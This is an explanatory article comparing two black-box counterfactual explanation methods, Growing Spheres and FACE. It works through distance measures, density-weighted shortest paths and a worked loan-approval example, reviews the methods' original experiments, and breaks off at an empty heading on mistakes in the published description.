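# Growing Spheres and FACE: Searching for Counterfactual Explanations by Sampling Shells or by Shortest Paths through Data

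## What a counterfactual explanation is and what a search for one needs

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to an input that would have changed a classifier's decision about it. The classifier can be any trained model that sorts inputs into classes. The usual example is a bank's model that approves or refuses loan applications. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) describe an applicant whom a bank refuses a loan on an income of £30,000, and who learns that she would have got it with £45,000. Her original application is the factual, written x, and the version with an income of £45,000 is the counterfactual.

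Much of the appeal of a counterfactual explanation is that the applicant doesn't need to know how the model works. A counterfactual can be stated in one sentence, whereas even the deliberately small neural network that Wachter and colleagues trained for one demonstration had 941 adjustable weights, too many to explain to a layperson.

A refused applicant usually has many counterfactuals. More income might change the decision, or less debt, or a bit of both, so any method for producing explanations has to choose among them. *Inverse Classification for Comparison-based Interpretability in Machine Learning* (Laugel, Lesot and colleagues, 2017) introduced Growing Spheres, which tests invented inputs at increasing distances from the factual. *FACE* (Poyiadzi, Sokol and colleagues, 2019) introduced Feasible and Actionable Counterfactual Explanations, which looks for a route from the factual through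 existing records. Both methods treat the classifier as a black box, which means they can submit an input and get a prediction back, without access to its internals. Each such call is a query. The two methods often return different answers because they rest on different ideas of what a good counterfactual is.

### Understanding the classifier, or advising the applicant

Karimi, Schölkopf and colleagues (2020), in *A survey of algorithmic recourse*, start from two questions that a refused applicant might ask: why did the bank refuse me, and what can I do to get the loan in future? One answer may not do for both, as an example from Beretta (2026), in *Towards Realistic Models of Change*, illustrates. A student answers five of ten multiple-choice questions correctly and fails. Had she ticked A on question 3 and B on question 6, she would have scored seven and passed. This explains her mark well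 but doesn't help her with next week's resit, for which she would do better to study derivatives and integrals.

When the purpose is to understand the classifier, a counterfactual that nobody could act on may be the most informative kind. Wachter and colleagues used a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam score. For the black students in the sample, the counterfactuals that led to an average predicted grade included a change of race to white. This is useless as advice, but it gives an auditor evidence that the prediction depended on race. A counterfactual that leaves race unchanged, however, does not show that race was irrelevant. *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (2025) describes how researchers also use counterfactuals to expose brittle behaviour in image and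 language models.

Algorithmic recourse is advice on what to change, and it must meet further conditions. The person must be able to make the change, which rules out changing a birthplace. The change must also still work after any side effects on other inputs. In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) describe an applicant who is told he needs a higher income and takes a better-paid job. This resets his length of employment, which the model also uses, and the bank refuses him again. Karimi and colleagues conclude that an explanation requires knowing only how predictions depend on inputs, while a sound recommendation also requires knowing how the inputs affect one another causally. Neither Growing Spheres nor FACE has a causal model of the inputs.

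The two purposes can conflict. A search that favours easily changed features gives better advice, but Barocas and colleagues point out that its result might conceal a decision that depended mostly on something like race.

Wachter and colleagues wanted counterfactuals to serve both purposes and also to give people grounds for contesting a decision. The two search methods were each designed for one purpose. Laugel and colleagues, who proposed Growing Spheres, write that their goal is insight into the classifier, not into the reality it approximates, and they accept that some of the inputs they generate may be absurd. Poyiadzi and colleagues, who proposed FACE, want the person to actually make the change that the counterfactual describes.

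### The problem that both methods try to solve

Write f for the classifier, e for a candidate input, and c(x, e) for the cost of moving from x to e. The search is then an optimisation problem:

minimise c(x, e) over all inputs e, subject to f(e) ≠ f(x).

The goal is to find the input that is easiest to reach from x among those the classifier puts in a different class. With more than two classes, one would normally replace the condition with f(e) = y′, where y′ is the class the person wants.

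The problem has older roots. Data-mining researchers studied it from around 2000 as "inverse classification", and Martens and Provost had a version for documents, which removed words from a web page until a classifier stopped labelling the page as adult content. The present form goes back to Wachter and colleagues, who stated it for classifiers in general and for continuous features such as income. Their version folds the condition into the quantity to be optimised:

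minimise over x′, maximise over λ: λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′).

Here x′ is the candidate, f returns a numerical score, y′ is the target score and d is a distance. The first term penalises a candidate for missing the target, and the second penalises it for its distance from x. The weight λ sets the balance between the two. With a small λ the best candidate stays close to x and misses the target, so one raises λ and solves again until the score is close enough to y′. Since such a search can get stuck in a local minimum, they ran it from several random starting points and kept the best result.

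Wachter and colleagues minimised the function with ADAM, a standard optimiser for training neural networks, which follows the function's gradient. A black box that returns only "approved" or "refused" provides no gradient. Artelt and Hammer (2019), in *On the computation of counterfactual explanations*, list gradient-free alternatives, such as evolutionary algorithms, but warn that good counterfactuals for a black box can be very hard to compute efficiently. Growing Spheres, which appeared about a month after the paper by Wachter and colleagues, was an attempt to find counterfactuals for this kind of black box.

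None of this determines c. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (Amgoud and Cooper, 2026) reports that the field still defines a counterfactual as the "closest" input with a different outcome, and that explainers differ in how they make "closest" precise. The definition an explainer uses can change which counterfactual it returns.

### Measuring distance

Most studies take the cost to be a distance, and most of the distances belong to one family. Subtract x from e, feature by feature, to get a list of changes. Then:

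- ℓ0 is the number of features that change at all. A small ℓ0 means a sparse explanation, one that mentions few features.
- ℓ1, or Manhattan distance, is the sum of the sizes of the changes.
- ℓ2, or Euclidean distance, is the square root of the sum of their squares: the ordinary straight-line distance.

Suppose one counterfactual raises the first feature by 0.3 and the second by 0.4, while another raises the first by 0.6 and leaves the second alone. The two-feature change has ℓ0 = 2, ℓ1 = 0.7 and ℓ2 = √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5. The one-feature change has ℓ0 = 1, ℓ1 = 0.6 and ℓ2 = 0.6, so it is smaller on every measure except ℓ2, the straight-line distance. Laugel and colleagues minimize ℓ2 + γ·ℓ0, where γ is a weight that the user sets. In this example, the one-feature change has the lower total for any γ above 0.1.

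Measuring distance across features assumes that a unit of one feature is comparable to a unit of another, which is almost never true of raw data. In the law-school data, one student had an earlier grade-point average of 2.7, an entrance exam score of 18.3 and a below-average predicted grade. Wachter and colleagues asked what would have brought the prediction up to average. With unscaled Euclidean distance, the answer was a grade-point average of 8.4, which no student can have, and an exam score of 20.6. A change of one grade point counted the same as a change of one exam point, although grades span a much narrower range, so the search changed almost only the grades. After they divided each feature's term in the distance by that feature's standard deviation, the answer became a grade-point average of 2.9 and an exam score of 34.1.

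Their preferred measure was ℓ1 distance, with each feature's change divided by that feature's median absolute deviation, the typical distance of a record from the median. With this measure, the counterfactual kept the student's grades at 2.7 and changed only the exam score, to 34.9. The median absolute deviation is also less sensitive to outliers than the standard deviation.

However, computing a median absolute deviation requires the training data, as Artelt and Hammer note, so a method that relies on it needs more than a prediction interface. How a change in one feature compares with a change in another also depends partly on whose data one has. Barocas and colleagues imagine one lender whose scaling equates a year in the job with $5,000 of annual income, and a competitor whose data make it $10,000. The two might give the same applicant different explanations, and neither figure reflects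 how hard it would be for her to work another year in the job or raise her income.

Even a well-scaled distance is a rough stand-in for effort. Beretta compares two people who both need another $700 a month, one earning $8,000 and the other $1,200. All three measures above give them the same distance. Distance is also the same in both directions, while saving money is harder than spending it. Counting how many population percentiles a person has to climb is a partial fix, although that measure is symmetric too.

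### Density, and what each method must have

The distance between two points doesn't depend on what other data is nearby. The counterfactual might describe an ordinary customer, or a combination of income, age and debt that no customer has ever had. Telling these apart requires the density of the data, which is how concentrated the records are around a given point. The crudest estimate is a count of the records within a fixed radius. A kernel density estimator gives a smoother estimate by placing a small bump on every record and adding up the bumps.

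Small, barely visible changes to a photograph can flip an image classifier's label. The altered photograph is formally a very close counterfactual, but informally it seems to lie just outside the space of real images. Wachter and colleagues therefore concluded that a counterfactual should come from a "possible world", and that this matters at least as much as closeness, but their formula has no term for it. Poyiadzi and colleagues made this requirement central. They argue that a counterfactual in a sparse region has no precedent in the data and that classifiers tend to be less reliable there.

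To use density one must have data, and this is the main practical difference between the two methods. Growing Spheres needs the factual, a classifier that answers queries with a class label, and features scaled to the same range. That is all. Laugel and colleagues have in mind a physician with a diagnostic tool, who knows neither what model is inside it nor which patients its makers trained it on. (Somebody still has to know the plausible range of each feature, or the scaling cannot happen.)

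Like Growing Spheres, FACE needs classifier queries and a distance. It also needs a set of records and either a density estimate or a substitute computed from the distances between neighbouring records. If the user sets a minimum confidence for the classifier's prediction, FACE needs a score and not just a label. Because FACE returns one of the records as the counterfactual, the data must contain at least one suitable case from the desired class. The survey by Karimi and colleagues lists the access that both methods require as "query", which correctly describes access to the classifier but omits the data set that FACE needs.

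### A loan decision with two features

An invented example shows the difference. A lender looks at two features, income and savings, each scaled from 0 to 1, and approves a loan when they sum to at least 1. The factual is an applicant at x = (0.30, 0.30), whose sum of 0.60 falls short by 0.40. The lender's data also include four other people, A to D. The last column below gives the crude density estimate, which is the number of records within 0.2 of each point, counting the point itself and treating x as a record.

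| Point | Income | Savings | Sum | Decision | ℓ2 distance from x | Records within 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.60 | refused | 0 | 2 |
| A | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.75 | refused | 0.150 | 3 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.90 | refused | 0.300 | 3 |
| C | 0.35 | 0.75 | 1.10 | approved | 0.453 | 2 |
| D | 0.55 | 0.55 | 1.10 | approved | 0.354 | 1 |

D is isolated. Its nearest neighbour, B, is 0.255 away, whereas A, B and C each have a neighbour within 0.16. Five records are far too few to estimate a density properly.

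The nearest input that the lender would approve is on the decision boundary at (0.50, 0.50). The applicant has to make up 0.40 in total, so if income rises by a, savings must rise by 0.40 − a. The squared distance is a² + (0.40 − a)², which is smallest when the two increases are equal, at a = 0.20. The distance is then √(0.04 + 0.04) = 0.283. No record in the data lies at this point, and only D is within 0.2 of it.

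The nearest point also depends on the distance measure. Under ℓ1, every way of splitting the 0.40 increase between income and savings gives the same distance, so there is no single nearest point. Under ℓ0, the nearest points put the whole increase into one feature, such as (0.30, 0.70), which is 0.40 away in a straight line.

Some people consider the best counterfactual to be the nearest input that gets a different decision, even if no one with those features has ever existed. Others would choose an input that a person can reach, judging by real cases, even if a nearer one would also have changed the decision.

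## The case for the nearest input, and how Growing Spheres finds it

The case for choosing the nearest input, realistic or not, starts from how little the user may know. In *Comparison-based Inverse Classification for Interpretability in Machine Learning* (2018), the published version of their 2017 preprint, Laugel, Lesot and colleagues imagine a journalist who writes for the news site Mashable and uses a tool to predict whether her articles will be popular. Like the physician with the diagnostic tool, she knows neither the model nor its training data, but she knows what the input features mean, such as the number of words in the title, and can submit as many articles as she likes.

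Laugel and colleagues call these assumptions weak, and they mostly are. The exception is the assumption of unlimited queries. *ACE* (Guerrero and Rojas, 2025) found that Growing Spheres often used tens of thousands of queries for a single explanation.

### What the smallest change reveals

An explanation for the journalist should describe the classifier's behavior accurately and be easy to read. Laugel and colleagues point out that these aims can conflict. A complicated classifier may not fit into a short rule or a list of feature weights, and a forced simplification can mislead. One earlier method explained each prediction with an arrow showing which way to move the input, but for inputs at the edge of the training data, the arrow could point away from the decision boundary. A counterfactual avoids this error because the method has already run the classifier on it and confirmed that the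 prediction changes.

They also cite research in which examples helped students grasp abstract ideas that they had not understood from formal explanations. This is weaker support, because the students in the main study they cite came up with examples themselves, whereas the journalist receives hers from an algorithm.

In his doctoral thesis, *Interprétabilité locale post-hoc des modèles de classification "boîtes noires"*, Laugel (2020) argues that an explanation of a single prediction should describe the part of the decision boundary closest to that input, which is where the nearest counterfactual lies. Geometry also supports choosing the nearest counterfactual. When the boundary is smooth, the shortest line from x meets it at a right angle, so the size of the change in each feature shows how strongly that feature affects the decision there.

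In the loan example, income and savings count equally, and the nearest change raises both by 0.20. Suppose the lender instead required 2 × income + savings to reach 1.4. The nearest change for the same applicant would then raise income by 0.20 and savings by 0.10, which is the same two-to-one ratio as in the rule. (The ratio does depend on how the user has scaled the features.)

Record C, by contrast, is a real customer whom the original lender approved. C differs from the applicant by 0.05 in income and 0.45 in savings. Someone who inferred the lender's rule from that difference would conclude that savings matter nine times as much as income, when they matter equally. A counterfactual taken from real cases depends on where the customers lie in the data as well as on the classifier.

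This is also why Laugel and colleagues can tolerate absurd counterfactuals. The classifier gives an answer at every point, including points that no real case occupies. They acknowledge that their approach resembles adversarial attacks, such as slightly altered photographs that fool an image classifier, but they distinguish the two by purpose. An attacker wants a change that nobody notices, while an explanation is useless if the reader can't see the change. Two years after the preprint, in *Issues with post-hoc counterfactual explanations* (2019), Laugel, Lesot and colleagues argued that a counterfactual should also lie close to real cases of its class and be connected to them.

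### The cost, and why the search takes two steps

Written out in full, the cost that Laugel and colleagues set out to minimise is

c(x, e) = ‖x − e‖₂ + γ‖x − e‖₀,

that is, the ℓ2 distance plus γ for each feature that changes. They chose straight-line distance as a reasonable default, since the user has no idea what notion of distance the classifier might use internally. The count of features is there because they assume that people find shorter explanations simpler.

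This sum is hard to minimise because its second term jumps by γ as soon as a feature changes at all, and the classifier returns only labels, with no gradient to follow. Growing Spheres therefore handles the terms one at a time. It first looks for a counterfactual at a small distance, then undoes as many of that counterfactual's feature changes as it can.

In the preprint and the published paper, this is a practical shortcut. In the thesis, Laugel drops the weighted sum on principle, because it can favor a distant counterfactual that changes few features. He wants the explanation to be short without giving up closeness.

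The two steps don't minimise the sum, and the weight γ appears in neither of them. Laugel and colleagues set γ = 1 in their experiments, but any other value would have produced the same explanations. In the loan example with γ = 1, the sum is 0.283 + 2 = 2.283 for the nearest counterfactual, (0.50, 0.50), and 0.400 + 1 = 1.400 for (0.30, 0.70), which changes only savings. The savings-only change has the lower sum for any γ above about 0.12, yet the first step of Growing Spheres ends up near (0.50, 0.50) whatever γ is. The method is more accurately described as a search for the nearest counterfactual, followed by a step that tries to reduce the number of changed features.

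### Step one: sampling outwards

Step one needs two settings, a starting radius η and a number of draws n. It runs as follows:

1. Draw n random points in the ball of radius η around x, and query the classifier on each.
2. If any of them is a counterfactual, halve η and draw n new points in the smaller ball. Repeat until a ball yields no counterfactual.
3. Set the inner radius a₀ to η and the outer radius a₁ to 2η.
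4. Draw n points in the shell between a₀ and a₁, and query each.
5. If none is a counterfactual, move the shell outwards: a₀ takes the old value of a₁, and a₁ grows by η. Go back to 4.
6. As soon as a shell yields at least one counterfactual, return the one closest to x.

The halving guards against a starting ball that is too big. If the ball contains counterfactuals, the boundary passes through it, and the nearest part of the boundary may be much closer to x than any of the points drawn so far. The search therefore shrinks the ball until none of the n points drawn from it is a counterfactual, and then works outwards. At that stage the ball appears to lie wholly on the factual's side, but it may still contain a small region of the other class that the sample missed.

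In the loan example, take η = 0.1 and n = 1,000. The nearest point that the lender would approve is 0.283 away, so the starting ball contains no counterfactuals and the search does not halve η. The shell from 0.1 to 0.2 contains none either. The next shell, from 0.2 to 0.3, reaches just past the boundary. At its outer edge, a draw is approved if its direction is within about 19.5 degrees of the diagonal along which income and savings rise equally. This range narrows closer in and vanishes at 0.283. Over the whole shell, about 1.2% of draws are approved. After 3,000 queries, the search has about a dozen counterfactuals and picks the closest, which might be (0.51, 0.495), at a distance of 0.287.

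The published version is a better starting point for implementing the algorithm, because the loop in the preprint's pseudo-code moves the shell outwards before drawing any points. Read literally, it goes from the ball of radius η straight to the shell between 2η and 3η, skipping the region between η and 2η. The preprint's prose gives the correct order, as does the published pseudo-code, which draws points before moving the shell.

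With η = 0.1, the slip does no harm in the loan example because the skipped shell contains no counterfactuals. It does the most harm after η is halved. Suppose the search starts with η = 0.5 and the ball contains approved points. The search then halves η to 0.25, and the smaller ball contains none. The counterfactuals in the first ball must therefore lie between 0.25 and 0.5 away, in the shell that the preprint's loop skips. The loop would move on to the shell from 0.5 to 0.75 and return a counterfactual at least 0.5 away, although the nearest is 0.283 away.

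To draw a point within a shell, the algorithm picks a random direction, with all directions equally likely, and then a random distance between a₀ and a₁. Laugel and colleagues describe the resulting points as uniform over the shell, but they are denser near the inner edge, where the same number of points falls in less space. Uniform draws would raise the approval rate in the last loan shell from 1.2% to about 1.5%. The thesis uses a different formula for the distance, a₀ + a₁U^(1/d), where U is a random number between 0 and 1 and d is the number of features, but this gives distances of up to a₀ + a₁, well outside the shell. A correct version draws a number uniformly between a₀^d and a₁^d and takes its d-th root.

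Laugel's thesis also usefully sets the thickness of the shells separately from the starting radius. In the earlier versions, η sets both, so a large η means thick shells unless halving reduces it.

A user can also limit which features the search may change. Laugel's (2018) workshop slides, *Instance-based Method for Post-hoc Interpretability*, give the example of a model that predicts whether a customer will buy a product. A marketing department can change the number of adverts it sends but not the customer's age, so it might let the search change only the number of adverts. This makes the answer more practical without requiring data on real customers, but it doesn't make the resulting combination of features any more realistic.

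### Step two: cancelling small changes

The counterfactual from step one lies in a random direction from x, so it usually differs from x in every feature. With 58 features, that makes a very long explanation. Step two resets the feature with the smallest change to its value in x and queries the classifier. If the result is still a counterfactual, step two moves on to the next smallest change. Once a reset flips the prediction back, it undoes that reset and stops. Laugel and colleagues call this a "naive heuristic", based on the idea that the smallest changes probably matter least.

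Suppose the loan example has a third feature, the day of the month on which the person applied, scaled from 0 to 1. The lender records the day but doesn't use it in the decision. The applicant's value for this feature is 0.50, and suppose step one returns (0.51, 0.50, 0.54).

| Stage | Income | Savings | Day | Decision | ℓ2 distance from x | Features changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual x | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.50 | refused | 0 | 0 |
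| After step one | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.54 | approved | 0.293 | 3 |
| Day reset | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.50 | approved | 0.290 | 2 |
| Savings reset as well | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.50 | refused | 0.210 | 1 |

Growing Spheres resets the day first because its change is the smallest, and the lender would still approve. Resetting savings next would lead to a refusal, so that change is kept. Growing Spheres therefore returns (0.51, 0.50, 0.50), which changes only income and savings.

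Each successful reset moves the counterfactual closer to x and removes a feature from the explanation, so Laugel gets sparsity without giving up closeness. He proves in the thesis that step two can shorten an explanation only when step one has overshot the boundary. If step one had found the exact nearest counterfactual, resetting one of its features and still having a counterfactual would give one even closer to x, which is impossible.

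In the loan example, the exact nearest counterfactual is (0.50, 0.50, 0.50), which already leaves the day unchanged. The change of 0.04 came from random sampling, and step two removed it. Step two can't turn a nearest counterfactual that changes two features into one that changes only one. When Laugel ran the algorithm on 32 points from an artificial data set with two features, it dropped a feature in only 2 cases. In a test on Boston housing data, drawing more points per shell tended to leave fewer features for step two to reset. Laugel concedes that a more accurate step one would require another way of keeping explanations short.

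Step two can also stop too soon. With the day included, the lender would approve only about 0.25% of draws in the shell from 0.2 to 0.3, so a modest sample may contain none and the search may move on to the next shell. Suppose it finds (0.40, 0.61, 0.62) there, at a distance of 0.347. The smallest change is now the 0.10 in income. Resetting it lowers the sum of income and savings to 0.91, so the lender refuses and step two stops. The applicant is told that she should have had more income, more savings and a later application date, although the date has no effect on the decision.

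Trying every combination of resets would prevent this, but the number of combinations doubles with each feature and reaches about 290 quadrillion for 58 features. A faster remedy would be to undo a failed reset and continue with the remaining features, which takes at most one query per feature. The thesis describes step two as continuing until no reset is possible, but its pseudo-code still stops at the first failure.

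### The original experiments

Laugel and colleagues first tried the method on 39,644 Mashable articles, each described by 58 numerical features. They trained a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, to predict whether an article would get more than 1,400 shares. Its AUC was 0.70, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They then ran Growing Spheres with η = 0.001 and n = 10,000 on all 11,893 articles in the test set.

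According to the preprint, 80% of the explanations changed 9 features or fewer, and none changed more than 17. The published paper gives these figures as 10 and 20 for the same experiment. Either way, step two cancelled most of the changes that step one had made. In later experiments for the thesis, no explanation changed more than 7 of the 18 features in a data set about reoffending.

The classifier predicted that one article, "The White House is Looking for a Few Good Coders", would be "not popular". Growing Spheres flipped this prediction by changing two features. The least popular Mashable article that the piece referred to would have needed 2,016 more shares, and the most-shared article for each of the piece's keywords would have needed, on average, 913 more. The journalist can learn from this that the classifier uses the popularity of her references and keywords.

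The same example shows how a counterfactual can be absurd. The average number of shares across all the referenced articles is also one of the 58 features, and the explanation leaves it unchanged. The least popular reference can only gain 2,016 shares without moving the average if other references lose at least as many, which a journalist is unlikely to be able to arrange. The explanation is still correct about the random forest, because the forest treats the minimum and the average as separate inputs and this pair of changes does flip its prediction.

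In the second experiment, Laugel and colleagues trained a support vector machine to tell 8s from 9s in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digit images. The classifier's AUC was 0.98. They expected the explanations to concentrate on the lower left of the digit, where closing a loop turns a 9 into an 8. Across 3,528 test images, no explanation changed more than 62 of an image's 784 pixels, or about 8%.

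In the preprint's two example images, many of the changed pixels lie in the lower left, but others are scattered elsewhere, and one of the supposed 8s still looks like a noisy 9. The published paper's examples are worse, because the changed pixels are spread across the whole image and those in the lower left don't form a line. A person would probably still read both images as the original digits.

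Laugel and colleagues suggest that the stray pixels may be evidence of an inaccurate boundary, since the classifier apparently relies on parts of the image that a person would ignore. The algorithm's randomness may also be a cause. Step one changes nearly all 784 pixels at random and step two keeps the largest changes, so a pixel can end up in the explanation just because step one happened to change it a lot. One run isn't enough to distinguish these causes. Pixels that reappeared in run after run would be much better evidence about the classifier.

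Neither experiment compared Growing Spheres with a rival method or tested it on users. Laugel and colleagues say this is because there is no agreed measure of a good explanation, methods differ widely in what they need and return, and user studies are difficult to design. They therefore used the number of changed features as a proxy for readability. In October 2018, Laugel still listed experiments with real users as ongoing work.

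*On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026) ran the original Growing Spheres code on 3,755 predictions from 21 data sets with between 7 and 60 features. Growing Spheres changed 3.5 features on average when the classifier was an ensemble of decision trees, and 9.8 when it was a small neural network. The paper's own method, which uses a solver with full access to the model to find a set of features that are all needed, changed about 2 for either kind of classifier. However, it doesn't limit how large those changes are. Straight-line distance favours many small changes over one large one, so a method that puts distance first will tend to change more features.

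## The case for an input reachable through dense data, and how FACE finds it

The nearest counterfactual lies beside the decision boundary, and a search that measures only distance doesn't account for where the real cases are. Poyiadzi and colleagues argue that the counterfactual it finds is therefore poor advice. They imagine an insurer that tells an applicant with a severe disability to do more sport, and a lender that tells low-skilled mortgage applicants to double their salaries. They call such explanations impractical and "sometimes outright offensive".

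The applicant with the disability can't reach the recommended state. The mortgage applicants might reach it, but probably only by improving their skills first, and the explanation omits that step. Poyiadzi and colleagues therefore want an explanation to include a realistic route as well as a realistic end point.

### The objections to the nearest input

If the data has no examples like the counterfactual, that is a useful warning sign that a person can't reach it, but it isn't proof. The combination of features may be missing because nobody can achieve it, or because people who have it rarely apply to this lender.

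Poyiadzi and colleagues also distrust the classifier's prediction at such a point, especially near the decision boundary. A wrong prediction can hurt a loan applicant even if it gets her the loan, because she may be unable to repay it. This objection matters less to an auditor, who wants to know what the classifier does near its boundary even if it is often wrong there.

Their remaining objection concerns the route. They illustrate it with a plot of four possible counterfactuals for one input. (The plot labels them A to D, but they have nothing to do with records A to D in the loan example.)

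| Candidate in the plot | Well clear of the boundary | Among dense data | Dense route from x |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, the nearest by ℓ2 distance | no | no | no |
| B | yes | no | no |
| C | yes | yes | no |
| D | yes | yes | yes |

Poyiadzi and colleagues choose D, although C is closer to x. C and D both lie among many real cases, but the data has a gap between x and C. A person could reach D in small steps, each ending in a state much like that of a real person, but would have to cross the gap to C in one large step. The records usually describe different people at one time, however, so a dense route doesn't prove that anyone has followed it.

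A route also puts the changes in order. *Counterfactual Explanations via Locally-guided Sequential Algorithmic Recourse* (Small, Clark and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a hospital patient who needs higher oxygen saturation and also needs to come off supplementary oxygen before discharge. One order may be easier or more likely to succeed than the other, but a counterfactual that presents both as a single change doesn't help anyone choose the order.

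Researchers still ask for counterfactuals that fit the data. Altmeyer, Buszydlik and van Deursen (2026), in *Counterfactual Training*, write that a useful counterfactual should be plausible given the data and respect limits on which features can change. Markou, Kalogeraki and Gunopulos (2026), in *FCx*, estimate local density to keep their counterfactuals in well-populated regions. These requirements apply to the counterfactual itself, while FACE also accounts for the density of the data along the path to it.

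### Length weighted by density

To compare routes, FACE needs a number that grows with the length of a route and with the sparseness of the data along it. Write γ for a path from x to a counterfactual, γ(t) for the position on that path at time t, and p for the density of the data. Let f be a positive function that gets smaller as the density rises. The density-weighted length of the path is the line integral

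D(γ) = ∫ f(p(γ(t))) · |γ′(t)| dt.

|γ′(t)| is the speed of travel, so |γ′(t)| dt is the length of the tiny piece of path covered in time dt. The integral multiplies the length of each piece by the value of f there and adds up the results. If f were 1 everywhere, the integral would equal the path's ordinary length.

In their experiment on synthetic data, Poyiadzi and colleagues used f(p) = −log p. With natural logarithms, each unit of path length has a weight of 0.51 where the density is 0.6 and 2.30 where it is 0.1, about 4.5 times as much. A detour through the denser region therefore has a lower total weight if it is less than about 4.5 times the length of the path through the sparser region.

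There are infinitely many curves between two points, so FACE considers only paths that run in straight lines from record to record. The weight of each such line, or edge, follows from the integral. Cut a path into short pieces. The density hardly changes along a short piece, so the piece contributes roughly its length times the value of f at its midpoint, and the sum of these contributions approaches the integral as the pieces shrink. FACE treats each edge as one piece. The edge between records xᵢ and xⱼ therefore has the weight

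wᵢⱼ = f(p((xᵢ + xⱼ)/2)) · ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖.

This is a good approximation only when the edge is short. The midpoint of a long edge can fall in a dense spot while most of the edge crosses empty space. *Actionable Counterfactual Explanations Using Bayesian Networks and Path Planning* (2025) describes FACE as using an integral along each edge, which would account for such gaps, but the original algorithm checks only the midpoint.

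### Three ways to build the graph

The neighbourhood graph has a node for every record, including x, and edges between records that are close together. Poyiadzi and colleagues offer three versions:

- With a kernel density estimate, FACE joins records that are at most ε apart and uses the estimated density at the midpoint of each edge.
- In a k-nearest-neighbour graph, FACE joins each record to the k records closest to it and infers the density from the length of the edge.
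- In an ε-graph, FACE joins records that are at most ε apart, as in the kernel version, but again infers the density from the length of the edge.

Inferring density from an edge's length avoids a separate density estimate, which takes a lot of data when there are many features. The denser the data around a record, the smaller the ball that contains its k nearest neighbours. In d dimensions, a ball of radius R has volume η_d·R^d, where η_d is the volume of a ball of radius 1. If the ball contains k of the N records, the density there is about k/(N·η_d·R^d). Replacing R with an edge's length gives a rough density for that edge.

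With −log p as the weight function, one long edge has a greater weight than two edges of half the length combined. The path with the lowest total weight therefore tends to use many short edges, which are available only where there are many records.

### Candidates and forbidden steps

FACE next finds the records that could serve as the counterfactual. The user names the desired class and can set a minimum confidence t_p for the classifier's prediction and a minimum density t_d. A record is a candidate if it meets these conditions. This takes one classifier query per record, and the predictions can be reused for later applicants. In the loan example, requiring at least two records within 0.2 of the counterfactual, including the counterfactual itself, would rule out D.

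These thresholds apply only to the end point. A path can pass through records of either class, and the lender refused both A and B.

A conditions function determines which steps a path may take. Given two neighbouring records, it returns true if a person could move from the first to the second. It can forbid steps that change a person's sex or make them younger. The age rule requires edges that can be followed in only one direction.

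Poyiadzi and colleagues suggest storing a base graph with the general rules built in. Each person can then remove more edges, such as those that require a divorce if he isn't willing to get one. If he wants to weight the changes differently, say by counting a new job twice as heavily as a new marital status, FACE has to build a new graph.

They consider this kind of knowledge essential to a useful counterfactual, and their insurance example supports this. Density alone might not protect the applicant with the disability, because a dense run of records could connect his record to those of healthy people who play sport. A rule against changing the disability would block that path.

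The conditions function checks one step at a time, so it can't directly limit the total change. If an applicant can raise her income by at most 0.1, a rule that forbids larger steps still allows a path with ten steps of 0.05. To enforce the limit, the user would have to compare each candidate with x.

Forbidding steps can also leave FACE with no answer. Suppose the loan applicant can't change her income. Both approved customers, C and D, have higher incomes than hers, so FACE can't reach either of them. Growing Spheres, restricted to changing her savings, would find a counterfactual near (0.30, 0.70), because it doesn't need a real customer at that point.

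### The cheapest path in the loan example

FACE finds the cheapest path with Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for graphs whose weights are never negative:

1. Give x a cost of 0 and every other record an infinite cost. No record is settled yet.
2. Settle the unsettled record with the lowest cost.
3. For each unsettled neighbour of that record, add the weight of the connecting edge to the record's cost. If the total is lower than the neighbour's current cost, replace that cost and note which record the path came through.
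4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the record just settled is a candidate.
5. Follow the notes back from the candidate to x to recover the path.

The first candidate the search settles is the one with the shortest path from the input. Every unsettled record is at least as far away along the graph, and extending a path can't make it shorter.

Suppose the density estimate is 0.6 at the midpoint of every edge among x, A, B and C, and 0.1 at the midpoint of every edge to D, with −log p as the weight function and ε = 0.40. Settling x gives A a weighted path length of 0.077, B 0.153 and D 0.814. A has the shortest path, so the algorithm settles it next. Going through A gives C a length of 0.232 and lowers D's to 0.697. Settling B next shortens neither path. C then has the shortest path of the unsettled records, and it is a candidate, so the search ends there.

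The table gives the result for three values of ε.

| ε | Cheapest path to C | Cost | Cheapest path to D | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | x–A–B–C | 0.234 | none | – |
| 0.40 | x–A–C | 0.232 | x–A–D | 0.697 |
| 0.50 | x–C | 0.231 | x–A–D | 0.697 |

FACE returns C in all three cases. If it used distance alone, it would return D at ε = 0.40, because D is only 0.354 from x. With density weighting, it would return D only if the density on D's edges were above about 0.52, almost as high as on the other edges.

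With ε = 0.20, the applicant gets something like a plan. She first raises her savings to 0.45, then to 0.60, and finally to 0.75 along with a small rise in income. With ε = 0.50, the path is a single jump from x to C, so she learns no more than she would from an ordinary counterfactual. If ε is below about 0.16, the edge from B to C disappears and FACE finds no counterfactual. Small and colleagues, two of whom also worked on FACE, point out that a small ε excludes people in sparse regions.

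C is 0.453 from x, 60% farther than the nearest point on the decision boundary. Some of the extra distance comes from requiring a real record, since even D, the nearest approved customer, is 25% farther from x than the boundary is. The rest comes from requiring a route through dense data.

Using real records also raises a privacy problem, because C, A and B are all customers of the lender. Small and colleagues object that FACE needs the entire data set, and their method, LocalFACE, uses only records near the route.

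The size of the data set is a practical problem too. Poyiadzi and colleagues write that the running time grows with the number of candidates, but one run of Dijkstra's algorithm from x finds the shortest paths to all of them. Building the graph is a bigger problem, because it requires comparing every pair of records. *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* (2022) ran the version of FACE in the software library CARLA on only a sample of the data, because that version's memory use grows with the square of the number of records. Poyiadzi and colleagues also suggest sampling, though it loses some accuracy.

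### Mistakes in the published description

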